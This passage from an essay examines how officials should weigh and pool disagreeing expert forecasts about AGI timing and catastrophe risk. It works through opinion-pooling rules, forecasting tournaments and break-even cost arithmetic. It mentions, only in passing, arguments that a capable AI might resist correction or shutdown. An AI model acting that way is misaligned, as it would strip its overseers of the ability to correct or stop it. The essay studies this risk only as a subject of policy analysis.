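- other experts' appraisals of them, including formal qualifications
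- their interests and biases
- their past records

He thought these would often leave the novice in doubt, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the attempt. Officials could not do that, because they had to make a decision whether or not they could tell who was right.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can see whether experts answer each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks it reasonable to infer that the first knows more. Those who warned of the danger did well by this test. Etzioni never answered the main criticism of his poll, and LeCun's point about emotions did not address Omohundro's example of a chess robot. The sceptics did better on timing, since they could name many things machines could not do, and Bostrom's side mostly granted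 that AGI was decades away.

Officials should not have relied too much on how well each side argued. Goldman warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. Bostrom had written a book on the subject, while many sceptics answered in an interview or a short submission. British MPs also heard Jennings and Cotton-Barratt on separate panels, so neither had to answer the other.

### When numbers count

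It seems natural to side with the larger group of experts. Goldman shows with some simple probability theory why this can go wrong. Take the claim that AGI is at least twenty years away. When an expert makes it, an official should multiply the odds that it is true by

P(he makes the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(he makes the claim, if it is false).

Suppose these probabilities are 80 and 40 per cent. The expert's opinion then doubles the odds, and an official who began at even odds moves to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

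But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the odds stay at 2 to 1. The same is true if he follows the first expert only some of the time, provided he is equally likely to do so when the first expert is right and when he is wrong. Ten independent experts who agreed would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but one expert and nine followers would leave them at 2 to 1.

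AI researchers' opinions were only partly independent. They competed with one another and criticised one another's work, but they also shared teachers, textbooks and a history. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts by the former head of MIRI, then at Open Philanthropy, found that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to guard against over-optimistic predictions. If a thousand researchers avoid predicting early dates because such predictions once embarrassed their field, their agreement gives an official only one good reason for caution.

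The people who expected AGI soon were hardly more independent. Of 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from a tight-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many through mailing lists.

Independence matters even more to the question of danger. Officials gained new evidence from a researcher who had studied Bostrom's argument and found a flaw in it, but not from one who had only heard colleagues laugh at it. The AAAI's statement that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence did not distinguish between these two kinds of researcher.

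### Qualifications and interests

Qualifications gave non-experts little help in choosing whom to believe, because both camps had them. LeCun was a pioneer of deep learning, and Russell had co-written one of the field's standard textbooks. Bostrom was a philosopher, so it was fair to prefer a computer scientist's opinion to his about what current programs could do. But Goldman points out that a qualification mainly shows that its holder has mastered the methods and beliefs that established members of the field think important. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and study learning systems, but not that they know when AGI will arrive or what it will do.

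Financial interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit funding, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund the more promising drugs, or researchers may have given their sponsors the benefit of the doubt, so the gap does not prove that anyone lied.

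Many sceptics worked for companies that sold AI, or depended on grants to develop it. The AAAI told the White House that it did not want false fears to curtail research. Researchers also had a professional reason to avoid talk of AGI, because their predecessors' exaggerations had damaged the field. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations might bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest.

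The people warning about AI had interests too. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute needed donors who took the danger seriously. Their staff had built careers on it and would have wasted years of work if the danger was imaginary.

Because people on both sides had interests at stake, an official could give extra weight to statements that went against the speaker's own interests. Russell was criticising the field in which he had built his reputation. Muehlhauser, while he was running MIRI, said he expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, although predicting an earlier date would have helped MIRI raise money. The AAAI's request for urgent work on safety is also more persuasive because the society wanted the public to worry less.

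### The record of AI predictions

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Predicting an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 takes special knowledge, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Nobody had yet seen AGI, so officials could check only predictions whose dates had passed.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did a slightly larger share of the non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had improved the predictions.

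Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at a task when they do it repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. An AI researcher who trains a network learns the same week whether it works, but one who predicts that AGI will arrive in forty years may never find out. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance.

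That goes too far for some questions about AI. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, published too late to help the officials, checked researchers' predictions about particular milestones. It found slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest, although text generation and coding progressed sooner than they had predicted. Researchers seem to have had some skill at predicting near-term progress in their own field, but far less than they would need to predict the date of AGI.

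The study by Armstrong and Sotala has weaknesses. Armstrong had to turn vague phrases such as "within thirty years" into single dates. Experts and laypeople favoured similar dates, but that doesn't prove they are equally accurate. MIRI had commissioned the collection, and Armstrong and Sotala worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and some entries that seemed to come from a biased search. But these weaknesses hardly affect the main conclusion, that officials should be much less certain about any date for AGI, early or late.

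Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found it partly a myth that AI researchers had been promising thinking machines since the 1950s. Some sceptics thought this record counted only against the other side, so nobody needed to take the latest warnings seriously. Enthusiasm about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some of its most famous examples are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. The collection Muehlhauser used contains only three published forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992.

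Even so, people who said "not yet" had the better record. In Michie's poll, 27 per cent of respondents expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and they were wrong. The rest expected a longer wait and were right about at least those 20 years. This is evidence for the sceptics, but it is weaker than it looks. A geologist who predicts every January that there will be no great earthquake that year will build up an excellent record, but will still be wrong in the year one happens.

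The same history includes a case that weakens the argument for deferring to AI researchers in particular. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, attacking the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser read it expecting to be unimpressed, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to Dreyfus, and when they did they often misrepresented him. A government that consulted the leading AI researchers in 1965 would have been too optimistic about AI, and would have done better to listen to Dreyfus. The sceptical researchers of 2016 could cite him as an earlier sceptic who was largely right, but his case is not evidence that AI researchers forecast well.

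Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933 shows how an expert's knowledge can mislead him. He knew as much as anyone about splitting atoms, and he was right that the methods then in use took more energy than they released. But his knowledge covered only methods that existed, and within a day Szilard had thought of another. Jennings's assurance to MPs in 2016 had the same limitation, because it was based on the fact that nobody knew how to get from existing techniques to general AI.

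However, people retell Rutherford's story because he was wrong. A sceptic could just as easily list warnings that came to nothing, though those cases are often disputed too. People often describe *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, as a failed prophecy of doom, but MIRI's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) notes that some academics think its failures are overblown. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason not to treat a leading expert's "never" as final, but it is no reason to think the expert is probably wrong.

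### Building AI and understanding its dangers

Three kinds of knowledge were relevant to governments: how to build AI, how to forecast its progress, and what the arguments about its dangers were. A witness could know how to build AI but lack the other two. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has compared this to software, where a developer is not necessarily a security expert.

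Goldman separates the main questions of a subject from questions about the existing evidence and arguments, and about what prominent researchers think of them. Even in his weaker sense of the word, an expert must know the evidence and arguments well. By that standard, an AI researcher who had never come across the argument that machines might resist correction was not an expert on whether AGI would be dangerous, even if he wrote excellent programs.

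The best evidence on how many researchers knew the arguments comes from after the period in question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, on how well they knew terms from machine learning and AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

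The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Of the respondents who knew little or nothing of "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term well or fairly well. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

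Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Only a tenth of the roughly 1,090 people he emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. As a group they knew the terms well and were much more worried than the other respondents, so they could have produced a large part of the correlation.

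People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of all respondents agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, but far fewer were familiar with the term for the argument behind it.

Field ran a more direct test, giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. These included a passage by Russell on the dangers of AI and a news article that did not mention those dangers. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the readings about danger should have changed some minds. Opinions moved only slightly, and Field could not show that the readings had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, the result counts against the idea that the sceptics would have changed their minds if someone had explained the argument to them.

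The survey mainly suggests that many capable AI researchers do not know the arguments about catastrophic risk well. There is no reason to think that more of them did in 2016, when the subject was newer.

### Do people who study a danger already believe in it?

The sceptics could explain Field's findings by self-selection. People seldom spend their careers on a danger they think is imaginary, so those who know the arguments best may have been worried before they studied them. If so, their agreement shows only that worried people chose the subject.

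Selection of this kind affects forecasts of timing. According to AI Impacts, the median date in public predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among researchers who specialised in AGI and 2051 among other AI researchers, though the samples were small (13 and 16 predictions respectively). People who made public predictions also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with exciting opinions are keener to announce them. So an official who learned about AGI mainly from people who volunteered their views would probably have expected it too soon.

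Some people did change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had done so "fairly dramatically" about the importance of risks from advanced AI. Prior belief can't explain his later view. But he had also come to think more highly of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, where concern about AI was common. Those people may have influenced him, as well as the arguments.

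The sceptics' objection justified ignoring how many safety researchers believed in the danger, but not refusing to read their arguments. Under Goldman's formula, if a safety researcher would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, his belief should not change the odds, and counting a hundred people like him would add nothing. But his reasons can still be examined, and they are no worse for having come from someone who was worried from the start.

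Self-selection also affects opinion among those who build AI. Few people would join a field that they expected to end in catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt told MPs that those who do join may be optimistic about how fast it will progress. If so, sceptics' claims that AGI is probably decades away are more credible, because they go against that inclination. But an official should somewhat discount their claims that AGI will be safe, because people who thought otherwise were less likely to become AI researchers.

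### Which claims deserved deference

Governments were right to give AI researchers' views on timing considerable weight, since officials had no better source. Most researchers thought human-level AI was decades away, they had reached that view at least partly independently, and the leading pessimists accepted it. But officials should have adopted the researchers' best guess without the certainty of the most confident witnesses, because nobody had shown any skill at predicting AGI. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed the field, call forecasting its progress "extremely difficult", especially over longer periods.

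Neither camp had earned that sort of trust on the question of danger. Most AI researchers had not specialised in it, and most of those who had were probably worried before they started. On this question, officials needed to treat experts as Lackey recommends, as advisers who must give their reasons. AI researchers could still be authorities on particular facts, such as whether any existing program had a model of its own off switch or how often systems found unintended ways to score well. But their authority on those facts did not extend to assurances about machines that nobody had built.

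The policy claim combined a technical judgement with a political one. AI researchers were well placed to judge whether useful work on controlling advanced AI was possible yet. The majority who thought in 2016 that other AI research was more valuable deserved a serious hearing, but they were comparing one kind of AI research with another. Whether the public should pay for protection against an unlikely disaster, and how much, was a political question about how much risk people should bear, and ministers had to answer it.

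## Turning expert disagreement into a probability

An official who has heard ten experts disagree about the danger of AGI still has to set a budget. If she simply sides with the sceptics, she will plan as though the danger were zero, which few of them claimed. She needs a probability, or at least a range, because the sensible amount to spend on preventing a disaster depends on how likely it is. An engineer designing a sea wall likewise needs an estimate of how often the water will reach a given height, even when oceanographers disagree about it.

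Hard data on AGI were scarce, and Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, note that experts' judgements are valuable in such cases. Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that the result can be a consensus, which everyone adopts as their own belief, or a compromise, which the group acts on while its members keep their own opinions. An official needs only a compromise, so she can pool the opinions of experts who will never agree, but she should not report the result as what the experts think.

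### Three rules and ten experts

Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The simplest rule is to put these in order and take the median, the one in the middle. If n is even, the median is halfway between the middle two.

The linear average is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. If the experts count equally, each weight is 1/n.

The third rule uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of o = p ÷ (1 − p), so 20 per cent is 0.25, or 1 to 4. The geometric average of the odds is

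O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ,

and the pooled probability is O ÷ (1 + O).

Now suppose nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 20 per cent. With equal weights, the median is 0.1 per cent. The linear average is

(9 × 0.1 + 20) ÷ 10 ≈ 2.1 per cent.

The nine sceptics' odds are about 0.001 and the tenth expert's are 0.25, so the geometric average is

0.001^0.9 × 0.25^0.1 ≈ 0.0017,

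or about 0.17 per cent. The official has heard the same ten opinions each time, but the danger is one in a thousand by one rule and one in fifty by another.

The median's advantage is that nobody can move it much by exaggerating. If the tenth expert said 90 per cent instead of 20, the median would stay at 0.1 per cent. But it would also stay there if four of the ten experts said 20 per cent. If a fifth joined them, it would jump to 10 per cent. A large and well-informed minority can therefore have no effect on the median.

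If the official thinks that exactly one of the ten experts has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be that expert, she should use the linear average of their probabilities. Dietrich and List give another justification for linear averaging, based on a theorem. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear averages are the only rules that meet two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and if all the experts assign the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities match them. The first condition prevents anyone from changing the answer to one question by adding other questions to the list.

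The weakness of the linear average is that the highest estimates dominate it. The tenth expert alone contributes 2 of the 2.1 percentage points. If the nine sceptics each lowered their estimate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, the average would fall only to 2.0 per cent. Dietrich and List think the linear average can be justified as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, but not as the best use of the experts' evidence. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that linear pooling also tends to increase the spread of a forecast. The average of many researchers' forecasts for AGI will usually cover a wider range of dates than a typical researcher's own forecast. That wider range may be appropriate, given how badly people have predicted AGI.

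The geometric average takes more account of the sceptics' confidence, and it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose the release of GPT-3 led all ten experts to double their odds of catastrophe. The geometric average of the odds would double too, whether the official pooled the opinions before or after the news. The linear average would depend on the order. She would get 4.1 per cent if she pooled first and then doubled the odds, but 3.5 per cent if the experts revised their estimates first. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the geometric rule as an average of the experts' evidence.

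The great weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that a single expert who says zero brings the pooled probability down to zero, however worried the others are. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, so an official would have had to replace those zeros with a small number of her own choosing. Each tenfold cut in that number would have lowered the pooled odds by more than 40 per cent.

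### Which rule to use, and how to weight the experts

The median is best when the official suspects that some answers are careless or tactical, as in a large survey by email. It also describes a typical expert's opinion most fairly. The geometric average suits experts who have the same evidence but interpret it differently. The linear average is better when experts hold rival theories and one side may be wrong.

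In the AGI debate, anyone could read the leading laboratories' papers, and by Dietrich and List's test this shared evidence favours the geometric average. But the experts also disagreed about whether a capable machine would have reasons to resist correction. Many sceptics had probably never studied the arguments, so a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent may reflect confidence in one quick counterargument rather than a careful reading of the shared evidence. The linear average therefore seems slightly easier to defend for the danger of AGI.

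None of the three rules works well when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two engineers each start by putting the chance that a dam will fail at 1 per cent. One inspects the wall, the other inspects the foundations, and each independently raises the estimate to 5 per cent. All three rules give 5 per cent. But each engineer has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so the combined evidence puts the chance at about 22 per cent. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in such cases. But if the two engineers had read the same inspection report, multiplying would count it twice. AI researchers' evidence overlapped heavily, so multiplying their opinions would have made an official far too confident.

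When opinions overlap, the official can also change the weights. The table shows what happens to the ten-expert example if she does.

| How the official treats the experts | Median | Geometric average of odds | Linear average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten count equally | 0.1% | 0.17% | 2.1% |
| The nine sceptics count as one, because they all repeat one colleague's argument | 10% | 1.6% | 10% |
| She leaves out six sceptics who have never studied the arguments | 0.1% | 0.40% | 5.1% |
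| The worried expert counts for half, because he was worried before he studied the subject | 0.1% | 0.13% | 1.1% |

Each of these choices is defensible in some circumstances, and together they change the answer a hundredfold. An official who leaves the pooling to an adviser should therefore ask which rule the adviser used and how he chose the weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that plain linear pooling often outperforms more sophisticated methods, because those methods tend to fit quirks of past data. AGI had no past cases from which to learn better weights.

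AI researchers had earned more trust on timing than on danger, so an official might give them different weights on the two questions. Dietrich and List warn that a linear average whose weights vary from event to event can produce probabilities that do not sum to 1 across the possible outcomes. The official can avoid this by pooling the chance of AGI by a certain date with one set of weights, pooling the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then with another, and multiplying the results. If the first is 50 per cent and the second is 4 per cent, the chance that AGI arrives by that date and leads to catastrophe is 2 per cent.

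### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the official's problem, in which two people have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and still disagree. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally reliable at mental arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely.

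Adam Elga defends a general rule called the equal weight view. It says that a person should estimate beforehand how likely she is to be right if she and a friend disagree, and keep that estimate when they do. If she considers the friend her equal, the estimate is one half.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. If one friend added correctly and the other made a slip, the first has better reasons for her answer and need not change it as much. If the evidence didn't matter, two people who had both reasoned badly could reach a reasonable belief just by averaging their opinions. Kelly still counts other people's opinions as evidence, and he accepts that agreement among many independent peers can outweigh one person's own reading of the facts.

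The official has heard both experts' estimates but cannot check them herself. On Elga and Christensen's view, she should give the experts equal weight unless she has some reason to think one more reliable. That means pooling their opinions, but it doesn't tell her how. If the estimates are 0.1 and 20 per cent, the linear average is about 10 per cent, while averaging the odds geometrically gives about 1.6 per cent. On Kelly's view, the right probability depends on which expert has handled the evidence better, which she cannot judge directly. This gives her a reason to have the experts answer each other's objections before she sets any weights. If she still can't tell who has handled the evidence better, she will have to pool their opinions anyway.

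Elga makes an exception that applies to the AI debate. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each may reasonably doubt that the other is an equally good judge of the subject. Similarly, a researcher who thought that an intelligence explosion was a fantasy and that machines would never resist their owners had little reason to regard Bostrom as an equal on the subject. Both sides could therefore reasonably keep their opinions. An official who had no opinions on those questions did not have this reason to dismiss either side.

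### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If experts could persuade one another, officials would have less need to pool their opinions. In a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers had a good opportunity to try. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and discussed them in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results.

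The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts of human extinction, and a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded. They therefore offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This rewards careful thought about the evidence if everyone expects the others to think carefully too, but a forecaster could also win by guessing the fashionable answer.

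The median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. The two groups differed by more percentage points on this danger than on any other in the tournament. If an official gave the groups equal weight, the linear average of the two medians would be 1.7 per cent and the geometric average about 1.1 per cent. The choice of average matters much less here than in the ten-expert example, because the highest estimate there was 200 times the lowest.

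Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the tournament, suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

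Some participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, blamed the format. They recalled hastily written notes, week-long waits for replies and a steady loss of motivation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

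In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the organisers asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, which is another reason for caution. The effect on experts and superforecasters was probably smaller, because they are more used to thinking about probability, but nobody had measured it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they strongly disagreed. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of the worried participants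 who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public attention to the danger rather than the sceptics' arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Even so, one of them remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

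By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. The most surprising result was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

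Despite this result, an official could not have used the scores to decide whether the experts' higher estimates of the danger deserved more weight than the other group's. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. People who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about extinction as those who did badly. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

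The tournament's results came out in 2023, too late for the officials to use. They suggest that even a long debate between the two sides would have left a government with two very different estimates.

### Keeping the whole range

A pooled number also leaves out how far apart the experts were. Ten experts who all say 2.1 per cent have the same linear average as the nine sceptics and their worried colleague, but an official should treat the two cases differently, because in the second she has a good reason to find out what the worried expert knows.

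Climate scientists had already faced this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research for governments and seeks agreement among its authors. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that this search for consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcomes, and that policymakers then became anchored to those numbers. They said governments also needed to understand "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay".

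Their main example was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range excluded any future rapid acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, which scientists could not yet model well. A reader who remembered only the numbers might mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* also highlights the article's warning about carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming causes land and sea to release more carbon or absorb less of it. Michael Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process*, the panel sometimes omitted contentious points to get its main message across.

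Other scientists disputed this account in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter that called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk from rising seas. But the general point does not depend on who was right about that report. *Scientific Consensus-Seeking* notes that some political philosophers have a different objection to such assessments, that they hide legitimate disagreement.

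The comparison with AI is imperfect because climate scientists could name and measure the physical process they had left out, whereas the high estimates of danger from AGI rested on arguments and personal judgement. Oppenheimer and colleagues also thought consensus had been useful earlier, when the credibility of climate science was still in question. Research on AGI had not reached even that stage by 2016, so officials had less reason to expect an agreed figure and more reason to ask about the extremes.

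One formal way to preserve the disagreement is to use imprecise probabilities, which *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers alongside the averaging rules. In the simplest version, the official keeps every value between the lowest and highest estimates, here 0.1 to 20 per cent. However, one crank who says 99 per cent can make the range too wide to be useful. She can guard against this by recording how many experts gave each estimate, what they knew about the subject and which premise they disagreed about. She may still need a single figure for a budget calculation, but readers can then use the record to see the disagreement behind it.

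The 2016 White House report did give a range for timing, though only in a footnote. Neither that report nor the two British ones gave any figures for the danger itself, although the differing answers from the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey could have supplied a range.

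## Whether a small probability of catastrophe justified action

Preparing for an unlikely danger can be worth the money. Most houses never burn down, but their owners buy insurance because a fire could ruin them and the premium is affordable. Whether governments had a similar reason to prepare for AGI depends on how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it would be, and how much preparation would help.

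### The break-even probability

Economists usually compare such choices by expected value, multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability. On this basis, planning is worth its cost if

C < p × r × L.

Planning costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. It is worth its cost when p, the probability of catastrophe without planning, is above the break-even probability of C ÷ (r × L).

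Suppose a government could spend $500 million over ten years on monitoring AI and studying how to control it. Officials value the loss from a catastrophe at $10 trillion and expect the programme to remove 1 per cent of the risk. The break-even probability is

$500 million ÷ (0.01 × $10 trillion) = 0.5 per cent.

In the earlier example of nine sceptics and one worried expert, the median was 0.1 per cent, the geometric average 0.17 per cent and the linear average 2.1 per cent. Only the linear average exceeds the break-even probability. But if the loss is $100 trillion, about what the world economy produced in 2022, the break-even probability falls to 0.05 per cent and all three exceed it. A figure of $100 trillion greatly understates the loss from human extinction, so an official considering extinction did not need to choose between the three averages.

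These inputs are illustrative, and r is the least known of them. Surveys had at least asked researchers about p, but nobody had a comparable set of estimates for how much risk a given sum would remove. The break-even probability for the $500 million programme changes a great deal with r:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even if the loss is $10 trillion | Break-even if the loss is $100 trillion |
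|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 5% |

A sceptic who thought it was too early to do useful work on controlling AGI was in effect saying that r was close to zero. If he was right, the programme would have been a waste of money even if Bostrom was right about the danger.

The date of the catastrophe matters too, because economists usually give future losses less weight than present ones. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner notes in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004) that they typically reduce a loss by 2 to 10 per cent for each year of delay. If AGI were forty years away, a rate of 5 per cent would shrink a $10 trillion loss to about $1.4 trillion and raise the break-even probability from 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. At a rate of 2 per cent, the break-even probability would be 1.1 per cent. The sceptics' claim about timing could therefore weaken the case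 for spending even for an official who thought AGI dangerous.

But discounting gives absurd results over long periods. Gardiner quotes an example in which all the property in Denmark was worth about $238 billion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing it to the sea in 500 years would count as a loss of $6 today. He also cites the economist and philosopher John Broome, who objects that discounting largely ignores people who are now children or not yet born. These people would be most of the victims of a catastrophe forty years away.

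Some precautions also do some good even if the feared disaster was never going to happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes these as "dual purpose" policies. The White House had said in 2016 that the right near-term measures were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Suppose $400 million of the $500 million would have bought worthwhile improvements in the safety of ordinary AI systems. The extra cost of guarding against catastrophe would then be only $100 million, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.1 per cent. The White House treated this overlap as a reason to give superintelligence little weight in policy, but it was also a reason to think precautions would be cheap.

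### Whether it was safe to wait

Sceptics could accept this arithmetic and still advise governments to wait until they knew more. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes guidance that the White House budget office gave regulators from 2003 to 2023. The office told those who lacked data that they might consider deferring a decision while they gathered more, but that delay also has costs.

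The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam worth $20 million. The valley may turn out to be worth nothing or $30 million if left alone, with equal odds, so its expected value is $15 million and the dam looks better. But if the government first finds out which is true, it can build the dam when the valley is worthless and keep the valley when it is not. The average result is then

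0.5 × $20 million + 0.5 × $30 million = $25 million.

Waiting is worth $5 million more than building at once, before subtracting the cost of the delay. This gain is the option value of putting off an irreversible step.

Both sides of the AI debate could appeal to option value. A sceptic could say that regulating AI before understanding it might do lasting damage to a useful industry. But human extinction or a permanent loss of control would be irreversible, unlike most laws, which can be repealed. Option value gave governments a reason to avoid heavy regulation, and also a reason to start the slow work of training researchers and building expertise, because without it they might have few choices left when AGI was near.

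Information is valuable only if it might change the decision. Suppose the official thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the right probability of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and a one in ten chance that it is 20 per cent. With a loss of $10 trillion, the $500 million programme has an expected benefit of $100 million in the first case and $20 billion in the second. She should approve it on what she knows now. But a study that revealed the right figure would have a nine in ten chance of saving her from a net loss of $400 million, so it would be worth up to $360 million. If the loss from a catastrophe were $100 trillion, she would approve the programme whichever figure was right, and the study would be worth nothing to her. In any case, nobody knew how to carry out such a study, and forecasters debated the question at length in 2022 and 2023 without settling it.

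A government that waits is relying on a warning that leaves enough time to prepare and comes before the harm is irreversible. President Obama hoped in 2016 that later generations would see AGI coming and "figure it out". In the same *Wired* interview, Joi Ito of MIT gave a reason for thinking they would see it coming. According to an extract published by the Future of Humanity Institute, he said that general AI would need "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", which people could watch for. Obama replied, laughing, that somebody had to stay close to the power cord and pull it out when they saw this about to happen.

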